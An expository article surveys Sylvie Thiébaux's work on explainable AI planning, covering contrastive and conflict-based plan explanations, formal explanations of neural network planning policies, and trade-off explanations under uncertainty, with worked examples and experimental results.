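# Sylvie Thiébaux on explainable planning and automated decisions that people can understand

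## Why a planner's decisions need explaining

Sylvie Thiébaux is a French and Australian computer scientist who works on automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to work out which actions lead to a goal. She also works on diagnosis (inferring from observations what has gone wrong in a system) and on reasoning under uncertainty. EurAI (2026), the European association for artificial intelligence, elected her a Fellow in 2026 and lists her as research director at the University of Toulouse, where she belongs to a robotics group at the LAAS-CNRS laboratory. She is also a professor at the Australian National University (ANU), according to ANU School of Computing's *From Melbourne to Dublin* (2026). Her CV in Thiébaux, Gerchinovitz and colleagues' *HEROIC* (2023) states that she was elected a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence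 in 2020 and lists her as coordinator of TUPLES, a European Union project on trustworthy planning. The University of Bologna, one of the partners, dates the project from October 2022 to September 2025 and reports an EU contribution of about €3.8 million. Since 2021 she and her co-authors have published a series of methods for explaining a planner's recommendations to people.

### Planners, plans and policies

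A planner is a program that searches for actions leading from a given situation to a goal. It works from a planning model, a formal description of the possible states and of the actions, with their conditions and effects. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024), a primer that Thiébaux co-wrote, uses the example of a dog in a house. A state is a list of the facts that hold: the dog is in the bedroom, it is hungry, it is brown. Anything missing from the list counts as false, so this dog is not dirty. Moving the dog to the kitchen has one condition, that the dog is in the bedroom. The action deletes "in the bedroom" from the list and adds "in the kitchen". In general, an action $a$ has conditions $pre(a)$, adds the facts $add(a)$ and deletes the facts $del(a)$. The planner may use it in a state $s$ whenever $pre(a) \subseteq s$, and the next state is $(s \setminus del(a)) \cup add(a)$.

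Suppose the goal is that the dog is not hungry, and the model also has a feeding action that works only in the kitchen. The plan is then to move the dog to the kitchen and feed it. A plan in this sense is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal when every action has a known outcome. When outcomes depend on chance, a fixed sequence can fail. The dog might lie down on the way to the kitchen, for example. The planner then needs a policy, which is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Here the policy could be to call the dog again if it is still in the bedroom and to feed it if it is in the kitchen and hungry. A planner may compute a policy by search, or a neural network may learn one.

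A simple plan, such as how to feed a dog, needs no explanation, but a plan for a larger problem does, because the person who receives it can seldom redo the work behind it. In a world of 100 objects, the single relation "x is in y" already gives 10,000 possible facts. Chen and colleagues note that solving problems in this notation is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the length of the description.

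Even a small plan can be puzzling. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a warehouse in which two robots, Tom and Jerry, must get two pallets onto the right shelves. The plan has 13 actions and takes 20.003 time units, the shortest time possible. Partway through, Tom leaves shelf 1, which it has just prepared, and drives to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do. Tom moves because two robots cannot occupy the same place, and Jerry will need to stand at shelf 1 to deliver the second pallet. The plan lists the move and its time but not the reason, so a visitor would take the move for a mistake.

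In their survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (2020), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati trace this kind of puzzlement to two causes. People have much less computing ability than a planner, and they often judge the plan by a different mental model of the problem. A visitor may be puzzled for the first reason if they know that robots can't share a place but haven't traced Jerry's route, or for the second if they have never heard of the rule.

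Planning researchers often say their systems have an advantage in explaining decisions. Rahul Shome, a roboticist quoted by ANU School of Computing, says a planner can explain why it "does X but not Y", whereas language models tend to be less transparent. That is true in that a planner's explicit model contains the information needed for an answer, but somebody still has to design a program that extracts the answer and presents it in a form the user can understand. Thiébaux inherited two lines of work on that problem.

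### Correcting the user's picture of the problem

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues objected that earlier systems justified their plans in terms of their own models, which helps only a user who already shares the model. Their example is the Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Asked to carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, moves and puts the block down. Tucking the arm looks like a wasted step to a user who doesn't know why it is needed. The explanation is to tell the user that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the user's model includes that condition, the robot's plan is optimal in that model too.

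Let $C(\pi, M)$ be the cost of a plan $\pi$ in a model $M$, and $C^*_M$ the lowest cost of any plan in that model. A plan needs explaining when it is optimal in the robot's model, $C(\pi, M^R) = C^*_{M^R}$, but not in the human's, $C(\pi, M^H) > C^*_{M^H}$. A complete explanation is a set of changes to $M^H$, all taken from $M^R$, that makes the plan optimal in the changed model. To find the smallest such set, the program searches through models as a planner searches through states. It starts from the human's model, changes one item at a time, and stops when $\pi$ is optimal.

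A short explanation can fail once the user learns more. A user who hears only about the arm still doesn't know that the torso must be down, or that tucking the arm lowers it. If the user later learns only that the torso must be down, the robot's plan looks wrong again, because the user still thinks the torso is up. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic when no further correction can upset it in this way, and such explanations have to be more detailed.

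A more serious limit is that the method assumes the user's model is already known and written in the same formal language as the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would have to learn that model first. They also assume that the user, once corrected, can work out the best plan as well as the machine can. Both assumptions might roughly hold for an engineer who has worked with one robot for years, but they are hard to accept for a stranger in a warehouse.

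### "Why A rather than B?"

The other line of work uses the user's question in place of the missing model. A contrastive question has the form "why A rather than B?", where B is what the user expected. To find out whether people ask such questions about plans, Krarup and colleagues paid 15 people from outside the field to watch three animated plans: a family crossing a river by boat, six packages travelling by truck and aeroplane, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question that occurred to them, producing 157 "why" questions, 6 "what" and 5 "how". The researchers classified 151 of the 168 questions (89.9%) as contrastive questions about the plan.

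There are two reasons to read that figure with care. For two of the videos, the instructions asked specifically for questions about decisions or actions in the plan, which encourages "why" questions. However, the first video came without that instruction, and 65 of the 67 questions about it were "why" questions too. The "rather than B" is also often the researchers' reading of what the participant wrote. In the most common type, with 75 questions, the user asks why the plan contains some action, and B is the plan without that action. Only 35 questions compared the action in the plan with another specific action. Still, people who had watched a plan clearly wanted to know about its choices and hardly ever asked how the planner worked.

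Krarup and colleagues answer such a question by turning it into a new planning problem. If the user asks why Tom makes its odd trip to shelf 2, the contrast is a plan without that trip. The system derives a constraint $\phi$ that rules the trip out and adds it to the planning model $\Pi$. Every plan for the restricted model, $\Pi \times \phi$, is also a plan for the original problem that satisfies $\phi$. An ordinary planner solves the restricted problem, and the user sees the new plan beside the old one with the differing actions marked. Here the new plan cannot be faster, because the old one was already the shortest. But planners often return a plan that is good but not optimal, so the user's suggestion may be better. Krarup and colleagues think the system should acknowledge it when it is. The user can keep adding constraints as long as it seems useful, and can still reject all the plans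 at the end.

This procedure doesn't require the planner to have a model of the user's beliefs, only that the two share a vocabulary of actions and objects. The interface marks which actions differ, but the user has to work out why, for example that Tom was clearing the way for Jerry. When the planner finds no plan under the constraint, it reports only that it failed, which may mean that no plan exists or that the planner ran out of time or memory.

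### What all the alternatives have in common

A single alternative plan may also differ from the original in ways that have nothing to do with the user's question, and the user can't tell which differences matter. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) point this out in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*. They propose looking at every plan that does what the user asked for and reporting what all of them share.

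The building block is the plan property, a condition that the user cares about and that a plan either meets or fails, such as delivering a certain package or avoiding a certain road. One property entails another if every plan with the first also has the second. Eifler and colleagues apply this to oversubscribed problems, in which the user has more goals than the resources allow. In their running example, a truck with 13 units of fuel has three packages to deliver to three places, and a second truck has no fuel. Any two deliveries are possible, but not all three. If the user asks why the plan leaves out the first package, the answer is that delivering it would mean giving up one of the other two. This holds for all possible plans, so no other route would allow all three deliveries, but it no longer holds if the truck has 16 units of fuel.

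Thiébaux's later papers build on two notions from this approach. Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, which Thiébaux co-wrote, define both:

- A conflict, or minimal unsolvable subset, is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although some plan achieves every smaller part of it.
- A correction, or minimal correction set, is a set of goals whose removal makes the rest achievable, while removing only a part of it would not be enough.

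Their example is a parent's afternoon with three goals: shopping (S), cooking dinner (C) and taking the children to a match (M). The only conflict is {C, M}, because cooking and the match both fall in the evening. The full set {S, C, M} is also impossible, but it doesn't count as a conflict because shopping doesn't contribute to the clash. The two corrections are {C} and {M}, meaning the parent can give up either dinner or the match. Dropping both would also work, but it would give up a goal unnecessarily.

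Each correction must remove at least one goal from every conflict, without removing any goal unnecessarily. The corrections are the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, so a program that has found all the conflicts can derive all the corrections from them. Corrections can differ in size. In one of Eifler and colleagues' test problems, a planetary rover can take an image or collect samples of soil and rock, and the image conflicts with each of the samples. The conflicts are {image, soil} and {image, rock}, and the corrections are {image} and {soil, rock}. So if the user asks why the plan has no image, the answer is "Because then I can't take any of the samples."

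To find the conflicts, one of their algorithms starts with the full set of goals and uses a planner to check whether it is solvable. If it isn't, the algorithm removes one goal at a time and checks each smaller set. A conflict is an unsolvable set that becomes solvable no matter which goal is removed. A second version starts from the empty set and adds goals. In the worst case, the number of calls to the planner grows exponentially with the number of goals, so Eifler and colleagues tested the method on 45 standard families of planning problems, with budgets too small for all the goals. For comparison, they ran an optimal planner on the original problems. When the budget was a quarter of the cost of the cheapest known plan, their analysis solved at least as many problems as the optimal planner in 37 of the 45 families. That number fell to 25 at half the cost and 16 at three quarters. These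 counts use the best of four variants for each family, chosen after the fact, which slightly favors the method.

The list of conflicts is often short, but in one family it averaged 784, too many for a user to read. Answering a particular question takes less computation and usually gives a shorter answer, because the program treats the goals the user asked about as fixed and looks for clashes among the rest. In *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues later added algorithms to speed up the analysis.

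These experiments measured computing effort and the number of conflicts, but did not test whether people find the answers useful. The answers also identify conflicts without giving their causes. The customer with three packages learns that one of them must stay behind, but not that fuel is the reason. Eifler and colleagues describe this deeper "why" as an open challenge.

### The case for TUPLES

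The TUPLES project, with partners from universities and companies including Airbus, set out to make planners that people would be willing to use. Before the project's launch in 2022, ANITI, the artificial intelligence institute in Toulouse that coordinated it, argued in *TUPLES* that two kinds of planner did not inspire enough confidence for wide adoption. Planners that rely on a hand-written model are slow and adapt poorly to situations the model doesn't cover. Planners that learn from data are opaque and come without guarantees of safety. The project therefore aimed to combine the two, develop ways of verifying and explaining the results, and try them on cases ranging from help for airline pilots to football recruitment and waste collection.

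ANITI gives no figures to support its claim that distrust holds planners back, and it also cites slowness, which is an engineering problem. According to the ANU School of Computing, airports and warehouses already run on planning.

The argument about explanation is stronger. ANITI noted that methods for explaining neural networks dealt with isolated decisions, while the steps of a plan interact and change which futures remain possible. Baier, Keane and colleagues also find that sequential decisions raise explanation problems that single decisions do not. In the warehouse, for example, Tom leaves shelf 1 when it does because Jerry must set off for that shelf five and a half time units later. An explanation limited to the moment of Tom's decision would omit this reason. A policy is even harder to explain because each chance outcome leads to a different future.

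Conflicts became one of the project's main tools for explaining decisions. By March 2024, the partners had designed conflict-based explanations for scheduling and for several kinds of planning, including planning with uncertain outcomes, according to *Trustworthy Planning and Scheduling with Learning and Explanations*, a report in CORDIS, the EU's research database. They had also designed separate methods for neural network policies.

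## 2021 to 2023: readable behaviour and reasons for a neural network's choices

The methods described so far help a user who has the whole plan and can ask about it. But people who work near a robot often see only part of what it does, and that part can make a harmless plan look like a forbidden one. In *Computing Plans that Signal Normative Compliance*, Grastien, Benn and Thiébaux (2021) argue that a robot should choose plans that are unambiguously permissible, which they call acceptable.

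In their example, a truck must deliver a package and return to its depot without crossing area C while carrying the package. It can send messages from certain points on the way. Each message gives a location but no time or direction, and the observer reads the messages in order after the truck returns. The most efficient allowed plan is to drive out past point B1 and return, empty, through C. But a truck that carried the package through C and came home past B1 would send the same message. Sending messages from two other points, B2 and B3, is better because a truck that broke the rule could send the same messages only by taking an unnecessary detour.

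Grastien and colleagues turn this into a comparison of costs. Their program finds the lowest-cost permissible plan, $\pi_p$, and then the lowest-cost impermissible plan that would look the same to the observer, $\pi_i$. It accepts $\pi_p$ if $cost(\pi_i) - cost(\pi_p) \geq \delta$, where $\delta$ is a chosen threshold. Otherwise it forbids that set of messages and starts again. Deciding whether an acceptable plan exists is EXPSPACE-hard, so in the worst case it is at least as hard as planning. The comparison also assumes that a robot that breaks the rules will do so at low cost. That is reasonable for a robot that minimizes cost, but a faulty one could take any route.

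### What counts as a reason for a decision

An acceptable plan can reassure people without giving them reasons, which are especially hard to get when a neural network picks the actions. In 2018 Thiébaux, Sam Toyer, Felipe Trevizan and Lexing Xie introduced such networks, called Action Schema Networks (ASNets), which learn policies for planning problems. An ASNet alternates between layers of action modules and layers of fact modules, with a small module for every action and every fact in the problem. Each action's module connects only to the modules for facts in that action's conditions or effects. Modules for the same type of action, such as picking up a ball, share their weights, so a network trained on small problems can also handle larger ones. The last layer gives each action a score, and the policy takes the highest-scoring action whose conditions hold.

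The scores don't show which facts produced them, and Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023) set out to find those facts in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*. Their example is Yvette, who wants to drive to a holiday on the far side of a toll road. She can buy an expensive weekly pass online or pay cash at the toll gate, but she has neither a pass nor cash. The policy sends her to a cash machine, then through the toll gate to her destination. The reasons are that she is on the wrong side of the toll road, has no pass and has no cash. The first fact alone isn't enough, because with a pass or some cash she could have gone straight to the gate.

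A state here gives a value to every variable in the planning model, such as the weather, and a partial state $z$ gives values to only some of them. The partial state is an abductive explanation of a decision $a$ if the policy $\pi$ makes that decision in every state that agrees with $z$:

$$\forall s \in S:\quad z \subseteq s \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s) = a$$

The facts in $z$ are enough to determine the decision, whatever else is true. The complete state always meets this condition but is unhelpful as an explanation, so Selvey and colleagues look for a minimal explanation. If any fact is removed from it, the decision is no longer guaranteed.

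Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and João Marques-Silva had shown in 2019 how to compute such explanations for single decisions. Their method translates the model into a set of constraints and uses a solver to search for a counterexample, meaning a state that agrees with $z$ but leads to a different decision. If the solver proves that there is none, $z$ is an explanation. The program starts from the complete state, removes each fact in turn, and restores it if the solver then finds a counterexample.

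Because the steps of a plan depend on one another, Selvey and colleagues also define an explanation of a whole sequence. It is a partial state $z$ of the initial situation from which the policy always goes through the same $n$ actions:

$$\forall s \in S:\quad z \subseteq s \;\Rightarrow\; \pi^n(s) = a_1, \ldots, a_n$$

If the sequence reaches the goal, the explanation also guarantees that the same plan works from every state that agrees with $z$.

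### Testing the decisions one at a time

The obvious way to check a candidate explanation is to chain together $n$ copies of the network, one for each step, and run the solver on the whole chain. This quickly becomes impractical, because a 20-action plan requires 20 copies of a network that is already hard to analyze.

Selvey and colleagues prove that the solver can handle one decision at a time. They carry a partial state $z$ forward through the plan. Each action overwrites the values it changes and leaves the rest alone, including variables with no value. This gives a partial state for every step, with $z_1 = z$ and $z_{i+1}$ equal to $z_i$ after action $a_i$. Their theorem is that $z$ explains the whole sequence exactly when each $z_i$ explains the decision $a_i$.

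Half of this is easy to see. If $z_1$ guarantees the first action, then the next state must agree with $z_2$, which guarantees the second action, and so on. The other half is less obvious because the separate tests might be too strict. The solver could find a state that agrees with $z_2$ and leads to a different decision, even though no starting state that agrees with $z_1$ could produce it. It would then reject a valid explanation. The proof rules this out by working backwards. For any state that agrees with $z_{i+1}$, undoing the effects of $a_i$ gives an earlier state that agrees with $z_i$ and leads to it. This works only if an action always has the same effects and every combination of facts counts as a possible state.

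The algorithm follows from the theorem:

1. Start with every fact in the initial state and carry them all forward through the plan.
2. Remove one fact and ask the solver whether the first decision could now change.
3. If it couldn't, remove the same fact from the next partial state and test the next decision. Stop early if an action in the plan sets the variable itself, since the original value no longer matters after that.
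4. If any decision could change, put the fact back. Then go on to the next fact.

For a plan of $n$ actions and a model with $m$ variables, this takes at most on the order of $n \times m$ solver calls, each involving only one copy of the network.

Suppose Yvette's policy has four rules, applied in order. If she has passed the toll gate or has a pass or cash, she drives towards her destination. Otherwise, if she isn't at the cash machine, she drives there. Otherwise, if it is sunny, she withdraws cash. Otherwise, she buys a pass online. It is a sunny Friday, and she is at home with no cash and no pass.

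The algorithm first removes "Friday" and leaves it out, because no other day of the week would change any of the decisions. Then it removes "sunny". The first decision stays the same, because Yvette drives to the cash machine in any weather, but the second could change, because in the rain she would buy a pass once she got there. The algorithm therefore puts "sunny" back. It can't remove her location, her lack of cash or her lack of a pass either, so these also stay in the explanation.

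The weather has no obvious bearing on how to pay a toll, so a user should be suspicious when it appears in the explanation. An explanation of the first decision alone would have missed it. But the user still doesn't know what the policy does in the rain. When Selvey and colleagues introduce the example, they suggest that a network might have learned that people don't like going to a cash machine in the rain. The four-rule policy is odder, since it sends Yvette to the cash machine in the rain and then has her buy a pass she could have bought at home. Either behaviour would put "sunny" in the explanation. To tell them apart, the user would need to see the solver's counterexample or rerun the policy with the weather changed.

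### Results for ASNet policies

To test the method, Selvey and colleagues trained ASNets in a way that pushes many weights towards zero, then pruned the modules that no longer mattered. They encoded the networks for Gurobi, a commercial solver for problems that mix whole-number and continuous variables. They kept four domains where the networks had learned something useful: stacking blocks (Blocksworld), carrying balls between two rooms (Gripper), sliding tiles (n-Puzzle) and rearranging parked cars (Parking). They computed explanations only where the policy reached the goal within 150 steps, with a limit of three hours per problem, or four for Gripper.

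| Domain | Problems | Policy reached the goal | Explained in time, of those solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 2 to 10 blocks | 90 | 71% | all |
| Gripper, 1 to 15 balls | 15 | all | 93% |
| n-Puzzle, 2 × 2 grid | 11 | all | all |
| Parking, 2 cars and 2 to 4 curbs | 22 | 55% | all |

Selvey and colleagues left eight Blocksworld and two Parking problems out of the detailed results because the solver's numerical errors were too large.

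Chaining copies of the network took 5 to 10 times as long as the new algorithm. Chaining worked on the Parking and n-Puzzle problems, whose plans had at most six actions, but failed on Gripper with more than four balls and on the largest Blocksworld problems. The new algorithm used 1,442 solver calls to explain a Gripper plan of 41 actions.

The difficulty of each solver call mattered more than the number of calls. Blocksworld needed up to 2,176 calls and still scaled best, because each one was fairly easy. In Gripper, several balls were often equally good to pick up, and the policy gave them the same score. The solver then needed extra constraints to reproduce how the policy breaks ties, and these made it much slower. Calls also tended to get harder as the algorithm removed more facts. The method couldn't handle larger Parking and n-Puzzle problems because the pruned networks couldn't solve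 them and the ordinary ASNets were too big for the solver.

Every explanation was smaller than the network's input. In most Gripper problems it contained about a quarter of the input facts, but much of this reduction comes from the way the input is written. The explanation gives the location of the robot and of each ball, and most of the omitted facts follow from these locations. For example, if ball 3 is in room A, it is not in room B. So a user who asks why the robot acts as it does gets a list of where everything is. The n-Puzzle explanations are short for a similar reason, since much of the input describes which squares are next to each other, and that never changes.

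### Whether this helps someone decide what to trust

Selvey and colleagues want their explanations to help a user decide whether to trust a recommendation, but they tested this only indirectly. Their experiments involved no users and measured the size of the explanations and the computing time, on the assumption that a shorter explanation is easier to interpret. That assumption is plausible when the choice is between 5 facts and 100, but it is less clear that someone who reads 15 ball locations will understand the policy any better.

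The toll-road example makes a good case for using explanations to spot facts that shouldn't matter. Many facts are in an explanation only because the plan needs them. A policy may only choose actions whose conditions hold, so the explanation has to include every condition that the plan doesn't bring about itself. "Sunny" isn't a condition of any action in the example, so it can only come from the policy. The planning model lists each action's conditions, so a program could use it to separate the facts the plan needs from those that come only from the policy, which would make suspicious facts much easier to find.

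A suspicious fact may still be a false alarm, because the method allows every combination of facts, including impossible ones, and a fact may be in the explanation only to exclude an impossible case. Jianqiang Yu and colleagues had shown how to add knowledge about impossible states when explaining single decisions, but adding it to the step-by-step algorithm can produce explanations that are not minimal.

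It is riskier to draw conclusions from a fact that is missing from an explanation. If Yvette has both a pass and cash, either "she has a pass" or "she has cash" is enough to explain why she drives straight to the gate. The algorithm returns one of these, depending on the order in which it tries to remove facts. Selvey and colleagues say users should worry about policies that give people different advice depending on gender or race. If a policy offers a service to anyone who is a member or a man, "he is a member" is a complete and minimal explanation for offering it to a male member, even though the policy also uses gender. Selvey and colleagues compared two removal orders and found that size and running time changed only moderately, except in Parking, but two explanations of the same size can contain different facts.

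A minimal explanation needn't be the shortest one either. In separate work, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) covers sequences of decisions by networks that steer a robot or a simulated agent. Its definition allows an explanation to include facts from later steps as well as from the start. In a simple grid world, removing facts step by step took about a second and gave explanations with an average of 18 facts. A slower method that finds the shortest explanation took 39 seconds on average and needed only 7 facts. Each method finished on 99.7% of the runs, so their averages are roughly comparable. These networks had only eight inputs per step. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for neural networks in general, finding the shortest explanation is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. Roughly, this means that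 even if any candidate explanation could be tested instantly, the search would still be as hard as an NP-complete problem.

Trust also depends on whether the recommended plan is good, which an abductive explanation doesn't address. A policy can take a wasteful route for reasons that all look relevant. A contrastive question, such as "why not buy the pass before leaving home?", would expose the waste more directly. The definition covers failed sequences, but the experiments leave out every problem on which the policy failed, where users have the most to gain from an explanation. The requirement for a symbolic planning model is harder to overcome, because many learned policies operate where nobody has written one.

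### Larger networks

Selvey and colleagues expected progress to depend on better solvers, simplified problems and approximate explanations. Since then, much of the work on scale has used networks that classify images. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), Bassan, Elboher and colleagues shrink the network before analyzing it. Their program merges neurons that behave alike and tracks the error this introduces, so that any set of pixels that fixes the small network's decision also fixes the original network's decision. If the small network is too crude to settle a question, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. This reduced computing time by 36% to 56% on three sets of images, but one explanation for the hardest set, traffic signs, still took nearly three hours on average.

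Faster methods exist, but they don't prove that an explanation is enough to guarantee the decision. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues also tried two popular ones that test a sample of possible inputs, and at most 25% of the resulting explanations were enough.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gets a larger gain by discarding many pixels at once. Two pixels may each be irrelevant separately and still change the decision together, so the program calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group of pixels and discards the group only if that effect cannot change the decision. For one traffic-sign network, it produced an explanation of 322 pixels in 7.4 seconds, while the leading earlier method took 185 seconds and returned 338. On another of the four networks in the main comparison, its explanations were slightly longer than those of the earlier method. *FAME* also gives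 the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, trained on small photographs.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to planning. In these image experiments, the pixels outside the explanation may change only slightly, so the guarantee covers only images that look almost the same as the original. Selvey and colleagues allow the remaining facts to take any value. A fact with separate values, such as sunny or rainy, can't change slightly, so a planning method can't make the problem easier in the same way. Boumazouza and colleagues say that their algorithms can also handle inputs of this kind, but their experiments used only images.

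Another option is to train policies that are easier to analyze from the start. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) use networks whose hidden neurons are logical formulas built from "and" and "or". They trained these networks to imitate ordinary neural policies on 26 planning benchmarks, then checked whether the policies could ever reach an unsafe state. The check finished within 24 hours for only 5 of the ordinary networks. It finished for 12 of the formula networks trained to copy the original's choice of action, and these generally performed as well as the originals. It finished for 16 of those trained to copy the scores of all the actions, but some of these reached the goal much less often.

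Putrich and colleagues tested safety rather than explanations, but both tasks require a solver to find out whether a policy could choose a certain action in some set of states. A network that makes one task easier should therefore help with the other. Their benchmarks also include actions with chance outcomes, which the method of Selvey and colleagues doesn't cover. Selvey and colleagues suggest extending it by following every possible outcome and testing the decision on each branch, which would need many more solver calls.

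## 2024: showing the trade-offs when outcomes are uncertain

Chance outcomes also make conflicts harder to analyse. A plan with known outcomes either avoids a storm or doesn't, so a program can check what else the plan must give up to avoid it. With chance outcomes, a policy may avoid the storm on most flights but hit it on a few. In *Explaining the Space of SSP Policies via Policy-Property Dependencies*, Steinmetz, Thiébaux and colleagues (2024) extended the approach of Eifler and colleagues to cover this case. Their method describes what any policy could achieve, whereas Selvey and colleagues had looked for the reasons behind one policy's choices.

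### Properties that hold with some probability

The method applies to stochastic shortest path problems (SSPs), a common way to describe planning under uncertainty. An SSP has a finite set of states, including an initial state and some goal states, and actions that each have a cost and lead to different states with known probabilities. The aim is to find a policy that is certain to reach a goal state eventually, at the lowest expected cost, meaning the average over many runs.

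In the paper's example, an aircraft on a small grid must fly two cells up to an airport. Each move takes one unit of time and has a one in five chance of leaving the aircraft one cell to the left of where it was heading, unless it is already at the edge. The fastest policy is to fly straight up and correct any drift, which takes 2.45 time units on average. However, the direct route passes through a storm, and the way round passes through busy airspace. If the aircraft never drifted, it could avoid either the storm or the busy airspace but not both, which is an ordinary conflict. Because the aircraft can drift, no policy is certain to avoid the storm.

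A policy property therefore needs a threshold. Steinmetz and colleagues define two kinds:

- A reachability property requires the policy $\pi$ to finish in a state where a condition $G$ holds with probability at least $\alpha$, written $P_G(\pi) \geq \alpha$. To cover events along the way, the planning model includes a fact such as "no storm so far", which becomes false when the aircraft enters the storm.
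- A cost property requires the expected value of some cost $c$, such as time or fuel, to be at most $\beta$, written $J_c(\pi) \leq \beta$.

The second kind limits the average rather than each flight, so a policy can meet a limit of five time units and still produce some flights of seven. Geißer, Povéda and colleagues accept this in *Optimal and Heuristic Approaches for Constrained Flight Planning under Weather Uncertainty* (2020), an earlier collaboration between Thiébaux's group and Airbus, because a strict limit would have to allow for the extremely rare flight with heavy headwinds all the way. On a transcontinental route, that could require more fuel than the aircraft can carry. The reason is sensible, but a user could easily mistake "at most five" for a guarantee about a particular flight.

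### What the user learns about the flight

Steinmetz and colleagues compare two detours. The first avoids the storm with a probability of about 0.78, the highest any policy can reach, but avoids busy airspace with a probability of only 0.168. The second avoids the storm with probability 0.752 and busy airspace with probability 0.36. The second looks like a good trade-off, because it more than doubles the chance of avoiding busy airspace while lowering the chance of avoiding the storm by less than three percentage points.

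These numbers don't show whether another policy would do better, so the program looks for exclusions. One set of properties excludes another if no policy can satisfy both. In the example, avoiding the storm with any probability above zero excludes avoiding busy airspace with a probability above 0.36. So a user who insists on a probability above 0.36 of avoiding busy airspace has to fly into the storm every time. Someone who had seen only the two detours would probably expect that accepting a slightly higher chance of flying into the storm would slightly reduce the chance of flying through busy airspace.

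Time limits add exclusions. If the flight may take at most three time units on average, the aircraft has no chance of avoiding the storm. A limit of five caps the probability of avoiding it at 0.752, which rules out the safer detour. Even a limit of eight doesn't raise the 0.36 for traffic.

The three time limits are versions of one property, and the looser ones are relaxations of the stricter ones. In general, a relaxation raises a cost limit, lowers a required probability or drops part of the condition. Steinmetz and colleagues adjust the definition of a conflict to account for relaxations. A conflict is now a set of properties that no policy satisfies, although each relaxation of the set that can be built from the user's list has a policy that satisfies it. This keeps the answers short. If eight time units are not enough for some combination, the program reports that and omits the same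 result for five and three.

The user has to supply the properties and the thresholds, and the explanation is poor if they are badly chosen. For example, someone who asks to avoid the storm with probability 0.8 learns that this is impossible, but not that 0.78 is possible, unless they also supply a lower threshold. Adding thresholds makes the answers more precise but gives the program more combinations to test.

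The answers also depend on the probabilities in the model. If the chance of drift were one in ten, the aircraft would stay on the direct route in 81% of its attempts to fly straight, compared with 64% in the example, and the figures for the detours would also change. For real routes, Geißer and colleagues took the probabilities from a set of weather forecasts, which they treated as equally likely. An exclusion computed from such data would be exact for the model, but readers could easily take "at most 0.36" to be more certain than the forecasts it is based on.

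### Testing combinations one at a time

Eifler and colleagues' faster algorithms for ordinary plans could find all the conflicts in one search, because a single state shows which properties a plan has met. No single state shows that a policy succeeds 75% of the time, since that depends on every branch the policy might follow. The first method of Steinmetz and colleagues therefore tests combinations of properties separately:

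1. The user fixes the properties that matter most, or none to get an overview of all conflicts.
2. The program picks a combination of the remaining properties and checks whether any policy satisfies it together with the fixed ones.
3. If a policy exists, the program skips every relaxation of that combination, because the same policy satisfies those too.
4. If no policy exists, it skips everything stricter, which must also be impossible.
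5. It repeats this until no untested combination is left, and reports the impossible ones that cannot be relaxed further.

The program orders its tests using MARCO, an algorithm described in *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2016). With this order, each exclusion is final when the program records it. A user can therefore start reading after the first one and stop the program at any time, although stopping early may leave other exclusions unfound.

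Each test treats probability as a flow. One unit enters at the initial state, splits wherever an action has several outcomes, and must all end up in goal states. The variable $x_{s,a}$ is the number of times the policy can expect to take action $a$ in state $s$. A cost property then becomes a simple sum,

$$\sum_{s,a} x_{s,a}\, c(a) \leq \beta,$$

and a reachability property requires at least $\alpha$ of the flow to end where the condition holds. A policy may have to continue after reaching the goal in order to satisfy another property, so the program also decides where to stop.

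Yes-or-no variables ensure that the policy picks only one action in each state. An action can carry flow only if its variable is switched on, and then at most a constant $K$. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that the test is correct if $K$ is large enough, but Schmalz and Trevizan (2024) show in *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* that $K$ is hard to choose. If $K$ is too small, the solver may find no policy when one exists, and the user would then be shown a conflict that isn't real. If $K$ is too large, numerical errors can let through policies that mix several actions. Schmalz and Trevizan also describe a standard solver feature that enforces one action per state without $K$.

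Writing down the flow for every state would be far too slow for most problems. Steinmetz and colleagues adapt I-dual, a search method that Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*. I-dual starts with a small part of the problem, finds the best policy for that part, and adds new states only where this policy leads. It uses optimistic estimates for the states it hasn't added. If the properties can't be achieved even under these estimates, they can't be achieved at all, and the program can stop without examining the remaining states. A later version, I2-dual, estimates all the costs and probabilities together, so it can recognize sooner that two requirements conflict.

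### Computing the trade-offs first

The second method ignores the thresholds at first and lists the best compromises. A policy belongs on the list if no other policy is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Neither detour excludes the other from the list, because one is better on the storm and the other on traffic. Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2023), in *Heuristic Search for Multi-Objective Probabilistic Planning*, had already developed search algorithms for problems with several objectives, but such algorithms allow policies that choose actions at random. Steinmetz and colleagues wanted policies without random choices, so they needed a new procedure.

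Their program finds one compromise policy, then keeps looking for another that is better than each earlier one in at least one measure, until no such policy exists. After that, it can check a combination of thresholds by looking through the policies it found for one that meets them all. The user can change the question and get an answer in a fraction of a second.

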